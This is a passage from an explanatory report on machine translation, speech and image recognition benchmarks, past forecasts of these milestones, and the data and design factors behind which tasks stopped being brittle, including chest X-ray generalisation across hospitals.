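The organisers of WMT's 2025 translation contest therefore chose harder texts, including opinion pieces, social media threads and automatic transcripts of videos. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human translations reached the top group in only six of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14 of the 15. The organisers used texts originally written in the source language and had professionals judge the translations in the context of whole documents, which avoided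 two of the flaws in Microsoft's 2018 parity claim.

The result is still weaker than it sounds, because it compares machines with particular translations that the organisers commissioned, not with the best that people can do. Scorers may also have missed many errors, as Popov and colleagues found with WMT's English-to-Russian translations.

How people produce a translation seems to matter a great deal. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) uses an automatic scorer to rank the entries in the 2026 contest. Translations that people made by correcting a draft ranked 1.3 on average, while those that people wrote from scratch ranked 13.3. But the scorer may simply be biased towards polished text over first drafts, a question the researchers leave to the official human evaluation.

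Automatic scores of translations are a poor substitute for human judgement. In 2025 the system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human scorers rated it considerably below the best systems. *In the Blind* (2026) describes a model that was asked to translate film dialogue into Kazakh and wrote fluent Russian instead. Three automatic scorers all rated the Russian above every Kazakh version.

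### Translation: the Last Translation Benchmark

The Last Translation Benchmark (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, September 2026) seems to contradict the WMT results. It contains 3,456 examples in 109 languages from 260 contributors. One task is to translate "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech. The usual Czech word for a nurse, "sestra", is feminine. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol and Google Translate all used it, although the nurses must be men because they hold a men's record.

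Each contributor wrote a text, a correct translation and one or more rules that a good translation must satisfy, such as not using "sestra" here. The website then showed how up to ten systems translated the text. It accepted the example only if all but two of the systems' translations broke a rule and the contributor's own translation passed. Another contributor then checked that the example was fair.

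The table gives results for the 911 text examples chosen largely because they were the most difficult. A language model checked the rules. In a separate study, 22 people gave translations of 317 examples scores out of 100, first without seeing the rules and then with them.

| Translator | Passed all rules | Human score, rules hidden | Human score, rules shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 99.8% | 81.4 | 90.8 |
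| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.9% | 77.0 | 68.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14.9% | 61.1 | 51.2 |
| Google Translate | 1.6% | 39.4 | 27.7 |

The contributors were looking for failures and still needed about ten attempts on average to find an acceptable example, so the first column does not mean that Gemini 3.1 Pro mistranslates 58% of ordinary sentences. The human pass rate is also high by design, because the website accepted an example only if every human translation passed.

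The human scores are a fairer comparison. People still led when the scorers did not know the rules, but by only four points. The lead grew to 23 points once the scorers knew them, probably both because they had overlooked real errors at first and because the rules made them care more about details they would otherwise have thought minor.

GPT-5.6 Luna, which contributors never saw, passed only 19.3% of the examples, so the selection did not just pick out peculiarities of the systems on the website. The models seem to fail because they rarely identify the problem themselves. When Zouhar and colleagues included the rules in the instructions, the models' average pass rate rose from 7.2% to 89.8%, though some rules contained the answer, for instance that "babka" meant a pastry. When the models had to write their own rules before translating, they passed only 12.9%.

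The test and the contest therefore measure different things. In widely used languages, the best models can match hired translators on whole documents and still miss clues a careful person would catch.

### Translation: languages needed in a crisis

The results are much worse for many languages that aid workers need. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested Google Translate, Microsoft Translator and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on sentences about COVID-19 in 36 languages. The paper counted systems as usable if they scored above 30 on BLEU and above 45 on chrF++, a similar measure that also compares sequences of letters.

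Of the African languages, only Swahili, Lingala and Arabic had usable translation both into and from English. About half had usable translation only into English, which helps an aid worker understand a patient but not reply. For Amharic, the best chrF++ score was 61 into English and 36 from English. Dinka, spoken mainly in South Sudan, had no system that was even borderline usable in either direction.

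When the test sentences appeared in 2020, more than half of their languages had no commercial translation system. Nearly all do now, but a system that offers a language may still translate it badly. When Bansal and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini for Kurmanji Kurdish, both wrote Sorani, another form of Kurdish that normally uses a different alphabet.

Translation quality can also fall without warning. Google's score for translating Somali into English was 58 in 2023, 37 in 2025 and 59 in 2026. Someone who tested the service in 2023 and relied on it in 2025 would have got much worse translations than in their test.

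The thresholds are rough, and the researchers checked them with people in only a few languages. Some of the language models were small, cheap versions, so larger ones might do better. But the differences between languages are too large for these choices to explain.

Translation between widely used languages works on unfamiliar material without retraining, rarely invents text, and has reached the level of many hired translators. Translation for Dinka, Kanuri and Nigerian Fulfulde has not become comparably reliable. For many languages in between, such as Amharic, translation into English is closer to the standard of widely used languages than translation from English is.

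### Object recognition: views, pixels and deliberate changes

Object recognition continued to improve after CLIP, though the gap in accuracy between old and new pictures barely narrowed. CoCa, a model that Google researchers released in 2022, scored 86.3% on ImageNet without training on its examples, and 82.7% on ObjectNet's photographs of objects in odd positions. It scored 80.7% on the newer pictures in ImageNetV2, almost six points below its ImageNet score, which was about the same drop as CLIP's.

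In 2024, Netta Ollikka and colleagues tested how well people and networks recognised objects in unusual poses, such as upside down. People did very well if they had enough time. Most of the networks and general-purpose models, including versions of GPT-4 and Claude, still did much worse. Google's Gemini did very well, so this failure does not seem to be an unavoidable limit of deep learning. When people saw the pictures only briefly, their accuracy fell to the networks' level, which suggests that the short viewing time in Geirhos and colleagues' experiment did favour the networks.

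Networks can also react to changes that people would not notice, such as a photograph moving sideways by one pixel. This can happen when a network pools values in fixed groups. Ofir Shifman and Yair Weiss (2024) found that a one-pixel shift significantly changed the numbers that leading models, including an open version of CLIP, produced for about 40% of test pictures. Such a change can alter the label when two labels have similar scores.

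Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. A person may see no difference between the original picture and the altered one. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described them in 2013, and developers still have no complete remedy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, the best networks get nearly every ordinary picture right. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) trained a network to resist such changes, and it got 74% of altered pictures right, three percentage points more than the previous best. People got only about 90% right, partly because some alterations changed what the picture showed.

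Adversarial examples can still fool object recognition systems in ways that users cannot see. They hardly ever arise by accident, so they matter little to someone sorting holiday photographs. They are a serious problem when somebody has a reason to deceive the system, for example to get a banned picture past a filter.

The old failure on ordinary photographs from new sources has largely gone, but some people have benefited more than others. Megan Richards and colleagues (2023) tested nearly 100 models on photographs of household objects from around the world. Accuracy differed by 7 to 20 percentage points between regions, even for CLIP models, and the differences were often larger for models that did better on standard tests.

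## 1960 to 2026: forecasts of these milestones and how they fared

Researchers have been forecasting progress in translation, speech recognition and computer vision since the 1960s. The early sceptics were mostly right that success was decades away, but less often right about what it would require.

### Translation

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, used one simple sentence to show why he thought the goal was out of reach. Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and a translator usually has to choose between two different words. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could make that choice. Readers can make it because they know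 that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen.

When colleagues suggested giving the machine such knowledge, he called the idea of a universal encyclopaedia "utterly chimerical", because people know infinitely many facts. Anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine do the same.

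Bar-Hillel accepted that a whole article might contain no such sentence, but argued that a human editor would have to check the output as long as such sentences sometimes occurred. Two years later, he made the stronger claim that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of translation by qualified humans, even for scientific texts (Bar-Hillel, 1962).

In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the US sponsors of translation research, reached a similar conclusion about the near future. Its report found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect" (quoted in Nelson, 1967, *Science*). A draft by the committee's chairman, Pierce (1965), defines machine translation as producing useful text without human translation or editing. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, says that the report ended substantial US funding for about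 twenty years and persuaded the public that machine translation was hopeless. A forecast that discourages research in this way is more likely to come true, although the methods that eventually worked also needed computers and text collections that nobody had in the 1970s.

In January 2018 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter revived the argument about understanding in *The Shallowness of Google Translate*, an essay in The Atlantic. He gave Google's neural system a passage about a couple who each have their own car, towels and library. French possessives agree with the thing owned, so "his car and her car" became "sa voiture et sa voiture", which doesn't show whose car is whose. Hofstadter thought machines could in principle understand language one day, but not soon. In 2023, after the release of GPT-4, he said in an interview that recent progress had shaken his beliefs about AI and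 frightened him, though this was more about machine intelligence in general than about translation.

### Speech

In 1969, John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had chaired ALPAC, wrote a letter about speech recognition to an acoustics journal. Furui (2015) summarises it in *Whither Speech Recognition?* Pierce thought general-purpose recognition was a long way off because people guess much of what they hear. On a noisy train, a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. Pierce concluded that a general recogniser would need intelligence and knowledge of English comparable to a native speaker's. Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research and resumed it several years later.

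Arthur Samuel, known for his checkers-playing program, argued in *The Case for the Voice Typewriter* (1973) that transcribing speech is much easier than understanding it. He imagined office workers dictating letters by telephone to a large computer, with some of the company's typists kept on to correct the results. He had little doubt that somebody would build such a system, but declined to say when.

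Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose company sold speech recognisers, predicted that people would dictate most text by 2009 and that telephones would translate between callers in the 2000s. In *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, Moore and Marxer (2023) report that speech researchers polled in 2021 still expected the first around 2050 and the second around 2034.

Developers can also underestimate how much their systems can still improve. When Deep Speech 2 beat human transcribers' 5.8% error rate on clean audiobook recordings in 2015, Amodei and colleagues suspected that generic systems could improve little on such speech without adapting to it. Radford and colleagues point out that the best error rate on that test then fell from 5.3% to 1.4% in seven years. The comparison is slightly unfair to the 2015 forecast, because systems trained on audiobooks have adapted to them. But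 Whisper still reached 2.7% without using that collection's training examples, so the human error rate was a poor guide to the limit.

### Vision

The best-known optimistic forecast is the Summer Vision Project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In July 1966, Seymour Papert proposed that summer workers build a large part of a visual system. The program would separate objects from their background and name them, starting with simple objects such as balls and bricks in July and moving on to objects such as cups and tools in August. Computers could not reliably recognize everyday objects until more than forty years later.

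In *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, Karpathy (2012) used a photograph of Barack Obama to argue for pessimism. A man is weighing himself while Obama, standing behind him, presses a foot on the scale and others laugh. To get the joke, a viewer has to recognise the scale from a few white pixels, know that pressing on it raises the reading, and work out that the man is unaware of the foot. The viewer also has to know that people worry about their weight and see that the onlookers are anticipating his confusion. Karpathy called the state of the field "pathetic" compared with what this task requires. He doubted that more data and a cleverer learning algorithm would be enough, and thought computers might need bodies and years of experience in the world.

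He published this in October 2012, the same autumn that AlexNet won the ImageNet contest. Ten years later, *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) presented a model that answers free-form questions about pictures. The model has no body, and it learned from web pages, captioned pictures and short videos. On a standard set of questions it scored 67.6% after seeing 32 examples, compared with 80.2% for a specialised system trained on 444,000. It sometimes invented answers that suited the question but not the picture.

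Testing a current model on the Obama photograph would show little, because Karpathy published an explanation with it that may be in the model's training data. Broader tests suggest that some parts of his list were harder than others. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* finds that general-purpose models from 2024 and 2025 were notably better at identifying what a picture contained than at judging its geometry. Newer models may have narrowed that gap.

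In September 2014 the web comic xkcd joked about how hard it is to explain which programming tasks are easy. Its programmer needs a few hours to write a program that checks whether a photograph was taken in a national park, but asks for a research team and five years to make it check whether the photograph shows a bird. About a month later, the photo site Flickr released a program that did both. Neural networks could already tell many bird species apart when the comic appeared, so it was out of date from the start.

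### Polls of speech researchers

Moore and Marxer give a more systematic record. Every six years from 1997 to 2021, they or their predecessors asked people attending a speech recognition workshop when various statements would come true. The table shows the median answers for some of these statements.

| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most new PCs come with dictation | 2000 | 2010 | 2015 | 2016 | 2020 |
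| Recognition is as accurate as the average human transcriber | 2020 | 2030 | 2035 | 2030 | 2030 |
| A caller can chat to a machine for ten minutes without noticing | 2050 | 2050 | 2050 | 2035 | 2030 |
| Telephones translate between two callers | – | 2030 | 2040 | 2035 | 2034 |
| Most recognisers have abandoned hidden Markov models | – | 2040 | 2033 | 2025 | 2025 |
| Most recognisers have abandoned n-gram language models | – | 2100 | 2045 | 2030 | 2030 |

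Between 1997 and 2009, the expected date for matching a human transcriber moved 15 years later, so the goal seemed three years further away in 2009 than it had in 1997. The share of "never" answers to the original twelve statements peaked at 28% in 2009, the year deep networks began to succeed on a small speech test. By 2021 it had fallen to 2%, although only 21 people took part, compared with 127 in 2009. In the 2009 poll, people with long experience in the field were neither more optimistic nor more pessimistic than the others.

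### The 2016 survey of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach several milestones. For translation, a system had to do about as well as a person who is fluent in both languages but not a trained translator, on most kinds of text and in most popular languages. The median forecast was 2024. The researchers also expected machines to match a typical person at transcribing accented speech in a noisy place by around 2024, and to answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert with web access by around 2023.

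Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. The 2,778 respondents in 2023 expected most of the listed tasks sooner than the 2022 respondents had.

### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Expected date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960: no fully automatic, high-quality translation | Foreseeable future | Right for at least five decades |
| Bar-Hillel, 1962: machines will not approach qualified translators | Never | Wrong for widely used languages |
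| ALPAC, 1966: no useful unedited translation of general science | Immediate future | Right |
| Papert, 1966: a program that names common objects | End of summer 1966 | Missed by more than 40 years |
| Pierce, 1969: general speech recognition is far away | None | Right, by about 50 years for clear English |
| Samuel, 1973: somebody will build a voice typewriter | None | Right, but the timing cannot be scored |
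| Kurzweil: most text is dictated | 2009 | Missed |
| Speech researchers, 1997: accuracy equals the average transcriber | 2020 | About right for clear English, too early for many other conditions |
| Karpathy, 2012: understanding pictures is very far off | None | Too pessimistic about answering questions, unclear for full understanding |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016: translation matches an untrained bilingual | 2024 | About right for widely used languages |
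| Grace and colleagues, 2016: transcription of accented speech in noise matches people | About 2024 | Unsettled, with serious failures remaining |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016: factual answers from the web beat an expert's | About 2023 | Unsettled, because simple tests do not include the expert |

### Errors about method

Bar-Hillel claimed that good translation requires knowledge of the world and that nobody could give a machine this knowledge. The second claim was wrong. He assumed that people would have to supply the facts, as Lenat and colleagues later tried to do, but language models acquired many of them by learning to predict text.

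Bar-Hillel also rejected an idea close to the one that worked. In 1949 the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested that a machine could determine a word's meaning by looking at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel answered that this would work only for an intelligent reader. A program that merely associated "pen" with "inkstand" would translate "The pen was in the inkstand" correctly and "The inkstand was in the pen" wrongly. He was right that simple associations would not be enough. Transformers do use the surrounding words, as Weaver suggested, but they learn how to use them by training on a huge amount of other text.

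His first claim has held up better. *The Box is in the Pen* (He and colleagues, 2020) tested neural translation systems on ambiguous sentences that require common sense, and the systems chose correctly only 60.1% of the time. *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) describes a system that translated a complicated sentence almost perfectly, except for the part that required common sense. Another system used the same term for both parties to a contract, which made the translation useless.

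Later models do better. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the best ones were about 90% accurate at telling a correct translation from a plausible wrong one when the choice depended on context. Not all of those choices required facts about the world, since some concerned pronouns or consistent wording. Current models can still miss such facts, as when they used feminine wording for the nurses who held a men's record.

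Bar-Hillel's conclusion about human editors does not easily follow, because qualified translators also make mistakes. A machine can match those translators overall while mistranslating some sentences that they would get right.

Pierce was also partly right about method, because modern recognisers rely on a great deal of knowledge about language. This is one reason they sometimes output sentences nobody spoke. But they can transcribe clear speech without anything like a native speaker's full intelligence, which supports Samuel's view that transcription is the easier task.

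The vision sceptics were too quick to rule out existing methods. Piekniewski (2016), in *Just how close are we to solving vision?*, ran standard ImageNet networks on video from streets and corridors and concluded that vision was far from solved. He was right at the time, but he also suspected that convolutional networks might be the wrong approach. Flamingo later processed images with a convolutional network closely related to those he had tested, trained on far more varied data.

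### Vague forecasts and selective memory

Several of these forecasts are hard to score because they do not define success. "Far away" could mean ten years or a hundred. Kurzweil's translating telephone arguably arrived in late 2014, when Microsoft released a trial version of Skype that translated calls between English and Spanish. The speech researchers who predicted 2034 presumably meant something more reliable or more widely used.

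Vague wording also makes the polls hard to score. The statement about matching a human transcriber does not specify the recordings, so it could be counted as true since 2016, when Microsoft claimed parity on telephone calls, or as still false for noisy conversations. Wording can also change the answers. In the 2016 survey, the median forecast was 45 years for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 122 years for machines that could do every occupation, which sounds nearly equivalent.

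The famous forecasts are not a fair sample either. People tend to repeat predictions that failed spectacularly or make a good story, and they often exaggerate them. The xkcd comic's caption says that Marvin Minsky, Papert's colleague, expected undergraduates to solve object recognition in a summer, which is more ambitious than Papert's written plan. People also turned ALPAC's cautious statement about immediate prospects into a claim that machine translation was impossible. Counting the successes and failures in the table would therefore not show whether sceptics or optimists are generally more reliable.

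Polls avoid some of this bias by recording everyone's answers, but only if somebody publishes the results. Moore and Marxer report that the 1997 results were so negative that the researchers agreed to keep them out of the open literature, in case they influenced funding agencies. The results appeared in 2005 with those of the second poll.

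## What the cured tasks had in common

Researchers applied similar neural networks to many tasks, but only some of those tasks lost their old brittleness. The explanation must therefore lie partly in the tasks. The cured tasks seem to share six properties that might account for their success:

1. People had already produced large records of the task being done, such as subtitles, translations and captioned pictures.
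2. Developers could collect in advance the kinds of input that the system would meet in use.
3. People mostly agree on the right answer.
4. The system only gives an answer and takes no actions that change its later inputs.
5. A single mistake usually does little harm.
6. Public tests with hidden answers kept score.

The table compares the five cured tasks with three that remain difficult. The entries are rough judgements.

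| Task | Large records | Inputs collected in advance | People agree | No actions | Errors tolerable | Blind public tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech transcription | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Translation | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Object recognition | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Question answering | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
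| Protein structure | Partly | Yes | Laboratories decide | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Chest X-rays at a new hospital | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Seldom |
| RNA structure | No | Partly | Laboratories decide | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Housework by robots | No | No | Partly | No | Seldom | Few |

No single property separates the cured tasks from the others. The best candidate is a combination of two, plentiful solved examples and conditions of use that resemble the training data. The other tasks lack one or both. RNA structure prediction has too few solved examples, X-ray programs are used in hospitals that differ from those in their training data, and household robots have both problems.

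### Four weaker explanations

Deep learning succeeded at some of these tasks even though people could not agree on the answers or work them out unaided. Professional translators often disagree about which translation is better, and nobody can work out a protein's shape by eye. Training needs reliable answers, but they can come from a laboratory as well as from people. Some evidence suggests that human agreement helps. In *Deep learning for classification of pediatric chest radiographs by WHO's standardized methodology*, a network scored 5% to 11% higher on outside images than on images from its own source, because human readers agreed about more of the outside ones. But images that people agree about are probably also easier to classify.

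Whether errors are tolerable depends on the use, and they usually matter less in film subtitles than in medical notes. Tolerance for errors helps explain why companies could release imperfect systems, but not why the systems improved.

Chess and Go show that a task can involve actions and still be cured. Every move changes the next position, yet computers beat the best human players. A program can play millions of games against itself at no risk, so developers can generate the positions it will meet. Actions seem to be an obstacle mainly when trying them out is slow, expensive or dangerous, as it often is for robots.

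The case for public tests is stronger. Liberman (2015) argues in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works* that they probably mattered more than digital data or new learning methods. In the mid-1980s, many US research managers distrusted speech recognition. Charles Wayne of DARPA, the US defence research agency, designed a programme that would be hard to fool. All participants received the same training data and scoring software, NIST held back the final test, and participants had to explain their methods to each other. The programme reassured funders and changed how researchers worked by letting them score every small change themselves. None of the 34 presentations at a 1983 language technology conference used a published data set or a formal measure, while all 274 at a 2010 conference used published data and evaluation methods.

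But tests alone were not enough. CASP had been testing protein predictions for more than 20 years before they improved sharply, and the RNA predictions it also tests are still mostly poor.

### How errors fall as data grows

Researchers recognized the importance of existing records before most of the cures. In 2009, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that speech recognition and translation had been the biggest successes in language processing even though they were harder than tasks such as sorting documents. According to the paper's abstract, reprinted by KDnuggets, large, noisy data can produce good models when people already do the task and leave such data behind.

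Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, measured how much more data helps. They trained networks on small and large portions of the same collections, using about 50 years of graphics-processor time in all. Over a wide range, the error followed a power law:

error = α × m^β

Here m is the number of training examples, α depends on the task and the network, and β is a negative number that determines how fast the error falls. The last two columns follow from the measured values of β.

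| Task | β | Share of errors left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object recognition (top-1) | −0.309 | 49% | 9 times as much |
| Speech recognition (characters) | −0.299 | 50% | 10 times as much |
| Translation (word pieces) | −0.128 | 74% | 225 times as much |

Suppose a speech recogniser gets 20% of characters wrong after training on 100 hours of speech. It should get about 10% wrong after 1,000 hours, 5% after 10,000 and 2.5% after 100,000. The first halving takes 900 extra hours and the third takes 90,000. This is why it mattered so much that the web already held huge amounts of captioned speech, which nobody would have paid people to produce just for training.

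Better network designs lowered the error but hardly changed β. For instance, two quite different speech networks improved at nearly the same rate with more data. Still, a design that removes a tenth of the errors helps as much as having about 1.4 times the data in speech recognition, or 2.3 times in translation, where additional data helps less.

The power law also has limits. With fewer than about 25 pictures per category, the image networks did little better than guessing. With very large datasets, labeling mistakes and truly ambiguous inputs should eventually stop the error from falling, although Hestness and colleagues did not reach that point. The value they reported for translation is also a projection, because the largest training runs had begun to do worse than the curve predicted.

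The law describes how errors fall on test examples that resemble the training examples, which is its main limitation as evidence about brittleness. Large datasets reduce brittleness mainly when they are also varied, as Fang and colleagues' experiments with CLIP indicated.

### Why rare cases need so much data

Suppose one web picture in 100 shows a dog and one in 100,000 shows a pangolin. A million pictures will include about 10,000 of dogs and ten of pangolins. Collecting 10,000 pangolin pictures this way would take about a billion pictures, most of them showing things the network already recognises well.

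Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, examined how much this matters for models such as CLIP. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 standard tests and estimated how often each appeared in the training data. To count, a picture had to show the concept and have a caption that mentioned it. They then compared these counts with the performance of ten CLIP models and 24 models that generate pictures from text. For the CLIP models, the relationship was roughly

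accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(number of training pictures showing the concept)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 10 percentage points and a concept with 100 pictures gets 30% accuracy. Then a concept with 1,000 pictures gets 40%, and one with a million gets 70%. Each further ten points requires ten times as many pictures. The line can't continue forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%.

The pattern might have arisen only because common concepts are more likely to have near-copies of the test pictures in the training data. To check, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million pictures most similar to the tests from a training set of 200 million. Overall performance changed considerably, but a concept's frequency still predicted how well the model recognised it. This doesn't fully show that rarity causes the failures, because rare concepts may also be harder. For example, a particular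 type of aircraft is both rarer than "aeroplane" and harder to tell from similar things.

Collecting another batch of web pictures may not help much either. The researchers found that largely the same concepts were rare in collections gathered in different ways. They also built a test of rare concepts called Let It Wag!, and even models trained on much larger collections did markedly worse on it.

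"Zero-shot" is a weaker claim than it sounds, because CLIP's training data usually included many pictures of the objects in the tests. Web-scale training removed failures on common objects in unfamiliar surroundings, but many failures remained on objects that are rare across the web.

### Chest X-rays at a new hospital

Medical imaging is a good test of these explanations because reading an X-ray is a form of object recognition. Hospitals have large archives, and the program only has to produce an answer from an image. Yet programs that did well at one hospital often did worse at others.

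*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. It measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a network scores a random patient with pneumonia higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. A network trained on X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

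The network could do well on the first test without looking at the lungs. Radiologists had reported pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays and 1.2% of the NIH ones. Another network could tell which of these hospitals an X-ray came from at least 99.95% of the time, using clues such as the markers that staff place in the picture. Now take a program that gives every Mount Sinai patient the same high score and every NIH patient the same low one. About 91.5% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, but only 20.1% of the other X-rays did. Counting ties as half right, the program's AUC is

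0.915 × 0.799 + ½ × (0.915 × 0.201 + 0.085 × 0.799) ≈ 0.86

Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 on their test set. When they tested the real network on each hospital separately, so that knowing the hospital didn't help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The result in Indiana was no worse, so most of the apparent drop seems to come from losing the hospital clue rather than from a sudden inability to read X-rays. The Indiana figure is uncertain because only 39 of its X-rays showed pneumonia, but a further experiment supports this reading. When the researchers chose training X-rays so that both hospitals had the same rate of pneumonia, the network performed about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals.

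More recent networks often rank patients well at new hospitals. Those in *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) lost only 0.9 to 2.7 points of AUC, on a scale of 0 to 100. But *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) describes a tuberculosis classifier that was nearly perfect on X-rays from its own source and much worse on two outside collections.

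Good ranking is also not enough for a program that has to decide which patients to flag. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks at NIH and tested them at Stanford and in Hanoi. One network's average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford. It still ranked patients well for edema (fluid in the lungs), with an AUC above 0.82, but the share of edema cases it flagged fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, or one patient out of 121. Presumably, nearly all of Stanford's patients scored below the cutoff that had worked at NIH. For some other conditions, the share of cases flagged went up.

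Staff can choose a new cutoff, but the definition of a cure excludes such local repairs. The same problem arose in breast screening, with a system that otherwise works well. On past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service, Google's system found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, while raising slightly more false alarms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that the researchers then ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, and had to reset its threshold because the data had shifted.

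Medical AI can be useful without being cured in this sense. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 breast cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and did not call more women back for further tests when they used it, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The radiologists chose when to use the system, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes a randomised trial of 105,934 women, which avoids that problem. Per 1,000 women, 1.55 cancers appeared between screenings with AI support, and 1.76 with the usual two human readers. In both studies, radiologists could correct the system's mistakes.

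### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an influential account of AI's history, attributes most of the field's progress to computing power. It argues that general methods that use a lot of computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the task. Building in knowledge helps at first and is satisfying to researchers, but progress then levels off, and the added complexity makes it harder to benefit from faster computers. Computation keeps getting cheaper, and search and learning can keep using more of it, as they did in chess and Go.

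Sutton's examples include speech recognition and vision. Speech researchers replaced rules about words and the vocal tract with hidden Markov models, then replaced those with deep networks. Vision researchers discarded SIFT. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because researchers had put so much effort into the knowledge they later threw away.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days in *A Better Lesson*, pointing out that convolution is itself human knowledge, because its designers built in the fact that objects can appear anywhere in a picture. He also argued that choosing training data, labels and network designs only moves the human work elsewhere.

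The first objection is now somewhat weaker, because transformers, which have fewer built-in assumptions than convolutional networks, became more prominent as computing power grew. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats this as support for Sutton. The second objection has held up better, as the work of filtering Whisper's transcripts shows.

Protein structure prediction is the hardest of the five tasks to reconcile with Sutton's account. AlphaFold 2 learned from fewer than 200,000 known structures, and its designers built in a lot of geometry. Sutton can answer that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term and that a more general system will overtake it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) similarly predicts that developers will need to know less about proteins, but that their systems will still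 benefit from concentrating on them. Such predictions are hard to refute, however, unless they include a date.

*The Illusion of Replacement* (Rezaee, 2026), a review of 186 papers on whether language-based models can replace specialised ones, also describes developers putting structure back into their models. Protein models that learned only from sequences were insufficient for some purposes, so SaProt's developers added symbols that describe the protein's local shape. Developers of models for chemistry and for tables of data independently made similar additions. Rezaee selected and assessed the papers alone, so another reviewer might have reached a different judgement about where language-based models can replace specialised ones.

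The two sides are easier to reconcile if built-in knowledge and data can partly replace each other. A network with a fact built in doesn't have to learn it from examples. This helps little when the web readily supplies millions of examples, but a great deal when a laboratory may need years to produce one. On this view, it was right both to build geometry into AlphaFold 2 and to leave a pronunciation dictionary out of Whisper.

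More computation also helps only when there is something definite to optimise. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (2025) makes this point about office work, where companies often cannot say precisely what a good result is. All five cured tasks had at least a rough way to score results.

### Explaining successes after the fact

It is easy to find something that five successes have in common. Suppose someone considers 20 irrelevant properties, each of which is true of half of all tasks. The chance that all five cured tasks share a particular one is 1 in 32. The chance that they share at least one of the 20 is

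1 − (31/32)²⁰ ≈ 47%

The actual chance of a false lead is probably higher, because the cured tasks are not independent. Work on speech recognition and translation, for example, used many of the same methods and often involved the same researchers.

People can also pick successes that fit their explanation. Edge's *Datasets Over Algorithms* argues that breakthroughs come soon after the right data set and long after the right algorithm. One of its examples is "human-level spontaneous speech recognition" in 1994, three years after the key recordings became available. Yet in 1995 recognisers still got about half the words wrong on telephone conversations. The deep network that later greatly improved results on Switchboard was trained on recordings more than a decade old.

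Comparing versions of the same task is more informative because it holds most other properties constant. Transcribing Moroccan Arabic involves no more actions than transcribing English, and a mistake does about as much harm. Translating into Dinka is the same kind of task as translating into French. Predictions of RNA and protein structures are judged in the same blind contest. In all three pairs, AI still fails at the task with far fewer suitable training examples. However, Moroccan Arabic also lacks a standard spelling, and RNA may be harder to predict for other reasons.

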